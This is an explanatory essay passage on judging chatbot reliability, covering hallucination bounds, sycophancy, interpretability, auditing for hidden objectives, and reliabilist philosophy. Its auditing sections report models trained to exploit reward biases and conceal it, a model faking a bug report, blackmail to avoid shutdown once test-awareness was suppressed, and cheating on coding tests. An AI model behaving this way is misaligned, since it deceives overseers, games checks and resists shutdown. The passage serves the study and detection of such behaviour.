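Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the share of the real text those statements make up. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense.

The inequality holds because both kinds of labelling mistake lead to errors in writing. If the model labels an error valid, it gives that error a probability above the threshold and will sometimes write it. If it labels valid statements wrong, it gives them very little probability. But the real text contains those statements, and a calibrated model has to put about as much probability below the threshold as the real text does, so most of that probability goes to errors. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the statements above the threshold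 had too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss.

A model can't tell whether some facts are correct unless it has seen them. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from other people's. To estimate how often a model will encounter a birthday it has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They calculate the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of examples.

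Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Eighty million of them are about one million well-known people, and each of the other 20 million is about somebody whom no other statement mentions. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements about people mentioned only once, is therefore 20 per cent. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that no other statement gives that person's birthday. So a new question from the same source has about a 20 per cent chance of being about a person the data never mention. A model that gives a date anyway will be right about once in 365 times, so we should expect it to get at least about 20 per cent of all questions from this source wrong.

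The exact bound is a little lower. For N statements of birthdays, it is

singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound is about 18 per cent with 100 million statements and δ at zero. With only a million statements, it drops below 8 per cent because the third term grows to nearly 12 percentage points.

The number of facts seen once in training is only an estimate of how much the training data is missing. The model may have memorised many of the facts it saw once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

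The bound applies to arbitrary facts, where every answer is equally likely in advance and knowing one person's answer doesn't help predict another's. It assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. It also assumes a calibrated model straight from pretraining, which gives a date about as often as the training text does. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would poorly imitate text in which people usually give dates, so δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered only from a stored list or a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

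Part of the criticism concerns an earlier version of the proof, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound becomes empty once the training text passes a certain size, unless a further assumption about probabilities is added. The earlier proof also assumes, in its basic form, that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true, which suits birthdays better than citations. A mathematician is more likely to have written about knots than about cattle, so a model can guess some parts of a citation better than chance.

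The tenant can't calculate a singleton rate for her chatbot because she doesn't have its training data. She can still infer from the theory that it is more likely to be wrong about arbitrary facts that few people have written down.

### Why guessing pays

Developers could use the later stages of training to teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a blind guess at a birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined were graded this way. The tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know", though perhaps less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

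"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, on average by answering, so it would do better to abstain. Answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent.

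The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows which behaviour would earn the highest score. Kalai and colleagues did not measure whether companies train their models towards these scores. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, and they put much of the blame on tests that the whole field shares. A company can penalise wrong answers in its own training whatever the public tests reward. They would reply that a model trained to abstain then looks worse than its competitors in published rankings. Either way, anyone who knows about the incentive should be wary of treating a precise answer as a sign that the model has the information.

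### The training cutoff

The training cutoff is the date of the latest text in a model's training data, so the model's weights can't hold a report of a later event. Musawi and Lu cite a growing body of research in which models did better on problems published before their cutoff than on later ones.

A model's stated training cutoff is less precise than it looks. Musawi and Lu warn that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company kept training the model after that date. The training data is also likely to contain little about the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years.

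### Tuning on approval

People often like to hear that they are right, so someone who knows that developers tuned a model on human ratings has reason to expect flattery from it.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the company explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to training and the system prompt.

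Although this is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, it supports the forecast that training on approval can produce flattery. It also shows how limited that forecast is, because OpenAI knew exactly how the model had been trained and still released the update.

The tenant can use the forecast when she words her question. Suppose she writes, "I'm allowed to keep a dog, aren't I?" and half of all leases allow dogs. A flattering chatbot might say yes to 95 per cent of hopeful tenants whose leases allow dogs and to 60 per cent of those whose leases don't. A yes would raise the chance that her lease allows dogs from 50 to only about 61 per cent, whereas a no would lower it to about 11 per cent. If she asks what the lease says about pets, without showing what she hopes for, the chatbot has less to agree with.

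### Three questions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot with no search tool when the Berlin Wall fell, what the title of a little-known engineer's doctoral thesis was, and who won an election held a month after the chatbot's training cutoff. The chatbot answers all three questions in the same confident tone.

A user can be very confident in a model's answer about when the Berlin Wall fell. The date appears in a huge number of documents, and even in 2023 GPT-4 was right about 99 per cent of the most frequently mentioned birthdays. The main danger with famous facts is that many people repeat the same mistake. McCoy and colleagues mention the saying "We are what we repeatedly do", which Will Durant wrote but people often credit to Aristotle. A model trained on what people write may well repeat the error.

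A thesis title supplied by a chatbot deserves little confidence if the thesis is little known. Few documents are likely to mention the title, many wrong titles are plausible, and the usual tests of language models reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own thesis and got three different made-up titles, all of which sounded like computer science. Other details in such an answer may be more accurate. GPT-4o named the right university and was one year off on the date. A user might treat the answer as a hint about where to look for the thesis, but shouldn't cite the title without finding it in a library catalogue.

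The training data can't contain the election result, so she should be about as confident in the answer as a well-informed person could have been before the vote. If the polls gave one candidate a 70 per cent chance and the chatbot names that candidate, she should be about 70 per cent confident that it's correct. If she had asked whether an earthquake had struck a certain town that month, a yes would be almost no evidence that one had.

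### When the forecast goes out of date

A search tool would change this ranking, because the chatbot could look up the election result and perhaps the thesis. Its errors would then depend more on which pages it found. Kalai and colleagues note that search reduces hallucinations, but that the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

Reasoning steps can also remove an error that people had correctly traced to a model's design. Models have trouble counting letters because they read text in tokens rather than single letters. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one. Sometimes a product changes but keeps its name. Willison noted on 2 May 2025 that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT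 had already had five major updates.

Even an up-to-date forecast mostly ranks kinds of question by risk. GPT-4 answered correctly for 23 per cent of the least-mentioned people, and nobody could have told from the training recipe which ones. The user may also misjudge how often the training data mention her subject, and two models from the same recipe may give different answers about it because of underspecification. To find out whether a chatbot had stored the engineer's thesis title or made up a typical one, someone would have to check the title or examine what the network did when it answered.

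## What inspecting the trained network can add

Looking up the engineer's thesis in a library catalogue would check only one answer, but learning how the network produces thesis titles could help users judge every title it gives. Interpretability research is the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Researchers hope to end up with the kind of description that engineers had of the thermometer before they built it.

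### Finding the parts and testing them

A network's neurons, the small units that each turn many incoming numbers into one, are hard to interpret individually. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, worked around this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute set of 30 million units to reproduce the output of the model's neurons with only a few units active at a time. They call these units features, and many of them correspond to something a person can name. To label a feature, the researchers read passages of text that activate it.

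For a given prompt, the researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output, and kept only the strongest connections. When the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The model also used a shortcut that skipped the Texas step.

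The resulting diagram describes the substitute units, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original network and activated California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin", this change would not have produced California's capital. The researchers had also settled on their labels before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to suit the result.

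An engineer could check a description of the thermometer in much the same way, by swapping one resistor for another. But the engineer can calculate the new reading, whereas researchers running these experiments mostly predict which answers will become more or less likely.

### How a model declines to answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. When they gave it the same question as plain text to continue, without the conversation format, it wrote that he plays pickleball. Pretraining rewards a plausible continuation, and later training taught the model to decline when acting as an assistant.

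In the traced mechanism, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. An unfamiliar name activates a second group, which strengthens the first. Features for people and subjects the model has information about suppress both groups. When the researchers asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features linked to him reduced the "can't answer" activity, and the model replied "Basketball".

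The researchers tested this account by activating and suppressing the "known answer" features. Activating them in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it respond with words such as "Hypothetical". Other results fit the account less well. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

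Even a partial account can explain a particular kind of error. When the researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous co-author of Lindsey's, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. It had apparently treated a familiar name as a sign that it had the requested fact.

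This adds to the forecast from training data, which is that models are more likely to get a fact wrong when few people have written it down. Models are generally more accurate about famous people, as GPT-4's scores on birthdays showed. But a model may be more likely to make up an obscure fact about a famous person than about a stranger, because the familiar name switches off the mechanism that would have made it decline to answer. The made-up thesis titles that Kalai and colleagues collected look like the same failure, but they came from other models. Lindsey and colleagues traced only one invented paper title in this way, so their work doesn't show how often the mechanism fails.

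### When the model's explanation is wrong

Inspection can also show whether a model's explanation of its answer is true. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model generated an explanation in which it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that it had done so.

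The model had learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. It had learned to add through a separate process, so nothing ensured that its explanation would match how it added. If the tenant asks her chatbot how it reached its answer about the dog, the reply is therefore more text for her to check, not a record of what the network computed.

A false explanation is more dangerous when the answer is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. Its written steps looked like a calculation, but the features showed that it had divided the suggested 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to reach the new one. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model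 could calculate, it got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

Someone who knew the model was trained on approval could have predicted this kind of flattery, but here the researchers identified it in a particular answer. They could have detected the answer's dependence on the hint just by varying the hint, but inspecting the network also let them describe how the hint entered the calculation.

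The addition study also gives a reason for optimism, because the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In one academic reference, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature did the same job in a new setting, much as a thermistor behaves the same way in a new thermometer. If many features are this consistent, engineers could use evidence about them from one task in another. Lindsey and colleagues have not yet explained how the model recognises that such a reference calls for addition.

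### How much tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from those successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The figure describes one team's experience with prompts it found interesting, so it doesn't show what share of a chatbot's answers are explainable, let alone trustworthy.

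Some of the gaps have known causes. The substitute units reproduce the neurons imperfectly, and the researchers can measure the discrepancy but can't interpret it. The method also takes as given how the network selects which earlier words to draw on, so Lindsey and colleagues could show how the suggested 4 affected the cosine but not why the model used the suggestion.

Failing to find a mechanism therefore proves little. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for a line's final word before the model began the line, but in only about half of the poems. In the rest, the model may have chosen its rhyme as it went along, or the substitute units may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

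### Auditing models with hidden objectives

In most of these experiments, the researchers started with a good guess about what they would find, but an auditor has to discover a fault that nobody has described. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model that reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, have certain fixed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or responses that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model text and read its replies.

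Of the four teams, only the three with fuller access found the objective. They searched the training data, wrote prompts that exposed the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features much as Lindsey's substitute units do. Fuller access clearly helped, but these teams had the training data as well as the network, so the result doesn't show how much they gained from inspecting the network alone.

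People who have learned the answer can't play the game again, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling what they found raised the rate to 42 per cent.

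In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the behaviour.

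Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the network. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. Tools that read or altered the network's activity did worse. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With models that had received the stronger training, they lowered success by between three and four percentage points on average. This is discouraging because inspection ought to be most useful when a model's answers conceal something.

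Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit overall for any type of model. In one case, the investigator detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with them, compared with 1 of 16 without them and 15 of 16 with the plain-text tool. In another, the hidden behaviour was writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The investigator saw features related to the format of competitive programming problems but didn't work out what they meant.

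These results may understate how much inspection helps, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a human expert might have understood the same clue. They may also overstate it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind leaves a compact trace in the network, which could make these models easier to examine than models whose faults developed during ordinary training.

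Auditors can sometimes identify a sabotaging model without inspecting its internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had an automated agent test three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. A researcher who reviewed the transcripts identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs, because the evidence against the others got lost among about 2,100 transcripts for each model. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide what it was doing, so the test doesn't show how well reading transcripts would work against models that were.

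### Words that do not reach the answer

A newer tool lists words that a network's internal state makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. At each layer, the network holds a long list of numbers, h, for every position in the text. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to h would alter the final layer at that position and every later one. They then averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. To read a particular state, they calculate

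softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where W is the matrix the network itself uses to turn its final numbers into scores for words. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because it picks out words that the state tends to promote in general, and not just a word that happens to come next in one sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-ranked words as the model began its answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older version of the lens, which leaves out J, found neither word in the trained model. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them in a list made up mainly of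 words like "assistant" and "chat".

Anthropic also used the lens in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, after failing to find a bug in an operating system's code, the model decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course, and "fake" before any word suggesting deception appeared in its text. These readings were internal evidence against a specific output, a bug report that a recipient could have mistaken for a real finding.

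Internal evidence can also make a record of good behaviour less reassuring. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional situation where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, but it often stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions in the network's activity that correspond to words like "fictional" and "scenario", the model made such statements in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. It still declined in the other 167, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. As in the Volkswagen case, the conditions of the test affected the result, although nobody programmed the model to detect tests.

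The lens shows only part of what happens in the network. It gives unreadable results in roughly the first third of the layers and finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. The patterns it detects account for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity, beyond what random directions would explain. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all deceptive reasoning passes through these patterns, and suggest that well-practised misbehaviour might not. The absence of "fake" from the list is therefore at best weak evidence that the output is genuine. Outsiders can test the method on models with public weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on one.

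### Probes for false statements

None of these methods is practical for a user who wants a warning while the answer is appearing on her screen. A probe could provide one. Researchers collect statements that a model has produced, label each one true or false, and record the network's activity, x, as it produced them. They then fit a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that

probability that the statement is false = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

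comes out high for the false statements and low for the true ones. The probe doesn't explain how the network produced a statement. Once researchers have fitted it, though, it needs only one weighted sum for each reading, so a chatbot could highlight doubtful words as it writes them.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 statements are false, and that a probe flags 80 of these along with 90 of the 900 true ones. A flagged statement then has a 47 per cent chance of being false, and an unflagged one about 2 per cent. A flag would be a good reason to check a statement but not to reject it.

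The probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied falsehood in its training examples. On an unfamiliar subject, it might then flag only 50 of the 100 false statements, and 225 of the true ones. A flagged statement would have an 18 per cent chance of being false, and an unflagged one about 7 per cent. The highlighting would look the same to the user, although it would be much weaker evidence that a statement was false.

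The mechanism for unknown names suggests one way this could happen. A probe trained mostly on questions about obscure people might learn to detect unfamiliar names. It would then flag an answer about Michael Batkin's sport but miss the paper wrongly credited to Karpathy, because it would rely on the same signal that caused the model's error.

Related tools have had mixed results outside the setting they came from. Sheshadri and colleagues mention probes that detected when a model with a hidden trigger was about to misbehave. They also took the average difference in a network's activity between honest and dishonest responses, and added it to the activity to try to make models more candid. But the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Altering a network's activity is more disruptive than reading it, so this isn't a direct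 test of probes, but it shows that a pattern separating honest from dishonest examples can mislead in use.

A detector can also miss a fault if it is used on the wrong inputs. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" were prominent in the lens at the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests. The lens showed no signal on other subjects, so testing it only on general questions would have missed the fault.

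### Explanations made after the fact

Some critics object to any attempt to explain a model after training. Oh (2024) sets out their case and replies to it in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. Cynthia Rudin argues that such explanations only approximate what a model does, and so can't provide real understanding. Other researchers have proved that, for most kinds of model, finding a short and faithful explanation is a problem with no known fast general solution. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that some popular methods of scoring each input's importance can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Researchers also rarely have a correct explanation to compare theirs with, so a false but plausible one may go undetected.

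Oh replies that science has always learned from simplifications that aren't strictly true. He distinguishes the natural phenomenon, the model's approximation of it, and the explanation, which approximates the model. Scientists usually care about the phenomenon. If an explanation suggests a hypothesis about a disease and an experiment confirms it, the scientist has learned something about the disease even if the explanation was wrong about the model. The mathematicians in Duede's example did something similar when they drew a conjecture about knots from their network and then proved it.

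Oh's defence is convincing for that purpose, but it doesn't extend to believing an output because of the explanation. He limits it to models that make scientific predictions and excludes generative models such as chatbots. If the tenant's chatbot claims to have relied on clause 14, she can read the clause, and the explanation has helped her even if it isn't true of the network. But to rely on the next answer without checking it, she needs an explanation that is true of the network, because she would be using it to judge how the chatbot is likely to reach that answer.

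Experiments like the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" partly answer the critics' objection about checking, because they test an explanation against the network itself. The test is incomplete, however. Lindsey and colleagues note that their method of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects inside the network, so they give most weight to changes in the final output. An intervention can also confirm that one part of the network matters without ruling out that other parts matter too.

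Such work also takes a lot of computing and labor. Researchers had to train 30 million units for one small model and group the features by hand for each prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their tools' raw output was too long and noisy for the investigator to use, so they had to filter it in several stages. A company that replaces its model has to repeat much of this work or assume that the new network works like the old one.

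Suppose researchers examined the tenant's chatbot and found that it uses the lease's pet clause to answer questions about pets. If they altered the clause and the answer changed to match, she would have a good reason to accept its answers about pets in similar leases, as long as the company kept the same model. If they found instead that it repeats what leases usually say, she should doubt its answer about any unusual lease, even if it had been right about every ordinary one. She could not conclude from either finding whether to believe the chatbot about her deposit.

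## Combining design information with a record of performance

Most people who rely on a machine never learn how it works and judge it by how often it has been right. If a housing lawyer had checked several hundred of the chatbot's answers about leases and found one in a hundred wrong, the tenant would seem to have good reason to believe its answer about the dog, even if nobody knew whether the network had used the pet clause.

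### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should judge a diagnostic program the way it judges some drugs, putting careful evidence of its accuracy ahead of an explanation of its workings. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before pharmacologists worked out how it acts, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody is sure why it works.

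Trusting a plausible mechanism without a record of performance can do harm. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When a trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo.

A drug's record is easier to rely on than a chatbot's because next year's tablets will contain the same compound, while the company may have replaced the chatbot's network by then. But a drug's record covers only certain patients. Adults had taken aspirin for decades before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damages the liver and brain, mostly in children recovering from influenza or chickenpox. Data from adult patients could not have revealed that danger, however many adults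 took the drug. London's examples show that a record can justify reliance without a known mechanism, but only for cases like those in the record.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed the same idea into a theory of when to believe a computer simulation. Humphreys had pointed out that a simulation involves far too many steps for anyone to check. Durán and Formanek answered with computational reliabilism, the view that a belief based on a simulation is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from Alvin Goldman, the philosopher who developed reliabilism, in which a good cup of espresso makes a good cup tomorrow more likely only if it came from a reliable machine rather than from a bad one by luck.

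Since nobody can follow the steps, researchers have to judge reliability in other ways, and Durán and Formanek list four. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can check whether models built differently agree. They can look at how well similar methods have worked before. They can also draw on expert knowledge, though Durán and Formanek consider it weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

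Durán and Formanek require researchers to justify these methods in turn, which ordinary reliabilism does not. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is worthless if the program that supplies its random starting positions produces a hidden pattern. A researcher who relies on a check must therefore be able to say why the check is reliable. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

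Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three groups of "reliability indicators". In one of his examples, researchers in 2020 used a program from the company BenevolentAI to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19.

The first group concerns technical performance. It includes accuracy and error rates, as well as how people specified, coded and maintained the system, collected the data and chose the architecture. For example, BenevolentAI's program used a search method that had worked well on similar problems. The second group concerns the scientific knowledge in the system, such as the known relations between drugs, genes and diseases that the program used. The third concerns how a community tests and debates the results. After the announcement, other scientists objected that baricitinib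 might weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the original researchers accepted limits on who should receive it.

Durán presents his theory as an alternative to explaining what happens inside an algorithm. The theory still relies on design information, because much of his first group consists of facts about the training recipe. He also defines reliability as a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, rather than as a past score. Both a record of performance and knowledge of how the system was built are evidence of that tendency.

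He uses a notorious example to show that a high score isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

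Durán objects that nothing connects the network's categories with what researchers know about crime, which depends on laws and social conditions. But a reliabilist can reject the claim without appealing to theories of crime. The score shows only that the network could tell these two sets of photographs apart. Even if it had found a real difference between the groups' faces, its record on the photographs would not show how reliable it would be among the general public. Suppose it classified 90 per cent of each group correctly. About two in five people in the photographs belonged to the criminal group, so about 85 per cent of those it labelled criminal would belong there. With the same accuracy in a town where one person in 100 has a conviction, it would be wrong about 92 per cent of the people it labelled criminal.

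### Instruments and experts

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting deep networks, but denies that a record of performance alone justifies them. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal test scores can behave differently on other data. In many fields, extreme cases are also common enough that a test set will miss important ones. Duede then asks whether networks deserve trust on the same grounds as instruments or experts.

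Some instruments work by a physical process. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation knocks an electron out of a gas atom, and that electron frees others until there is a measurable pulse. Astronomers in the seventeenth century trusted their telescopes before anyone properly understood refraction. Duede thinks this was reasonable because a physical process linked the star to the image, and it worked the same way every time within limits that the astronomers could find by testing. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on theory. Scientists can trust them because they know the equations, the methods for solving them, and when those methods apply.

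A deep network fits neither description. The computer running it obeys the laws of physics, but the network's output depends on a learned function, and nobody knows what principles that function follows or where they stop working.

Trust in experts has a different basis. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and reviewers have accepted the proof. According to Duede, this is reasonable only because somebody has examined the proof itself. If a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them, so trust in the outputs cannot be justified in this way. He concludes that trust in networks needs a new kind of justification, perhaps from researchers' experiments on them.

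Someone who has tested a thermometer at 36 and 38 °C can expect it to work at 37, because the thermistor's resistance changes smoothly with temperature. With a learned system, there is often no similar reason to expect success between tested cases. For example, GPT-4 could decode ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 but almost never those with a shift of 2.

Duede's case against relying on a record is weaker. Suppose a hospital picks 300 of last month's scans at random and a radiologist finds that the network read 297 correctly. The hospital then has good evidence of last month's error rate, regardless of how the network works. Other networks built and trained the same way might behave differently, but the hospital tested the one it uses. It needs a further reason only if it assumes that next month's scans will be similar, or that the sample didn't miss a rare, serious kind of error.

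Duede's argument about experts also applies only when a network outputs a claim without supporting reasoning. If a model writes out a proof, a mathematician can check the proof and ignore the network. Since Duede wrote, researchers have worked out some of what networks do. For example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered "Sacramento". These findings are still far short of the general principles he thinks we would need.

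### Choosing the reference class

A chatbot's error rate depends on what people ask it. It may be right about 99 per cent of questions on famous dates but only 20 per cent of those on obscure theses. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives the example of a disease that affects 2 per cent of patients. A program that declares everybody healthy is right 98 per cent of the time but wrong about every patient who has the disease. Stefan Buijsman, quoted in Durán (2025), *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, argues that anyone who calls a process reliable needs a method for deciding which range of cases to measure it over.

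Choosing a narrower class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. Suppose the housing lawyer has checked 10,000 of the chatbot's answers, including 400 about leases, of which three are about pets in leases that a landlord had amended by hand. If the tenant is asking about pets in such a lease, those three answers are the most relevant, but they are very little evidence. Engineers can combine tests of many thermometers because they know that some differences, such as the colour of the case, don't affect the reading. To use all 400 answers about leases, the tenant would need a reason to think that handwritten changes don't affect the chatbot's accuracy.

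Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, though reporters found that many of the claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. The program was not necessarily wrong, since doctors in different countries may follow different guidelines. But a Danish hospital could not assume that the American record would hold in Denmark. Accepting that reliability is local doesn't solve this problem, because the hospital still doesn't know which differences between the two countries matter.

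### Changed conditions and rare disasters

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Part of its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. The software was written to store a value related to horizontal speed as a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit. This problem had not occurred on the Ariane 4 flights, but an engineer could have predicted it by comparing the limit with Ariane 5's planned flight path.

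Humphreys later raised a related objection to reliabilism, arguing that a single terrible error can be reason enough to stop regarding a system as reliable, even if such errors are too rare to change its error rate noticeably. Durán replies that these errors occur because the evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a face recognition system tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks, so its users should claim only that it is reliable for uncovered faces. In another of his cases, the program NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as misusing drugs because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody who vouched for the program had considered whether it could distinguish a patient's prescriptions from her pets'.

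Durán also allows for bad luck, such as a random fault in one run, and proposes running the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is very unlikely to be random. This test is useful, but an error that doesn't recur may still be systematic. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and the likely cause each time was that the model did not have the fact.

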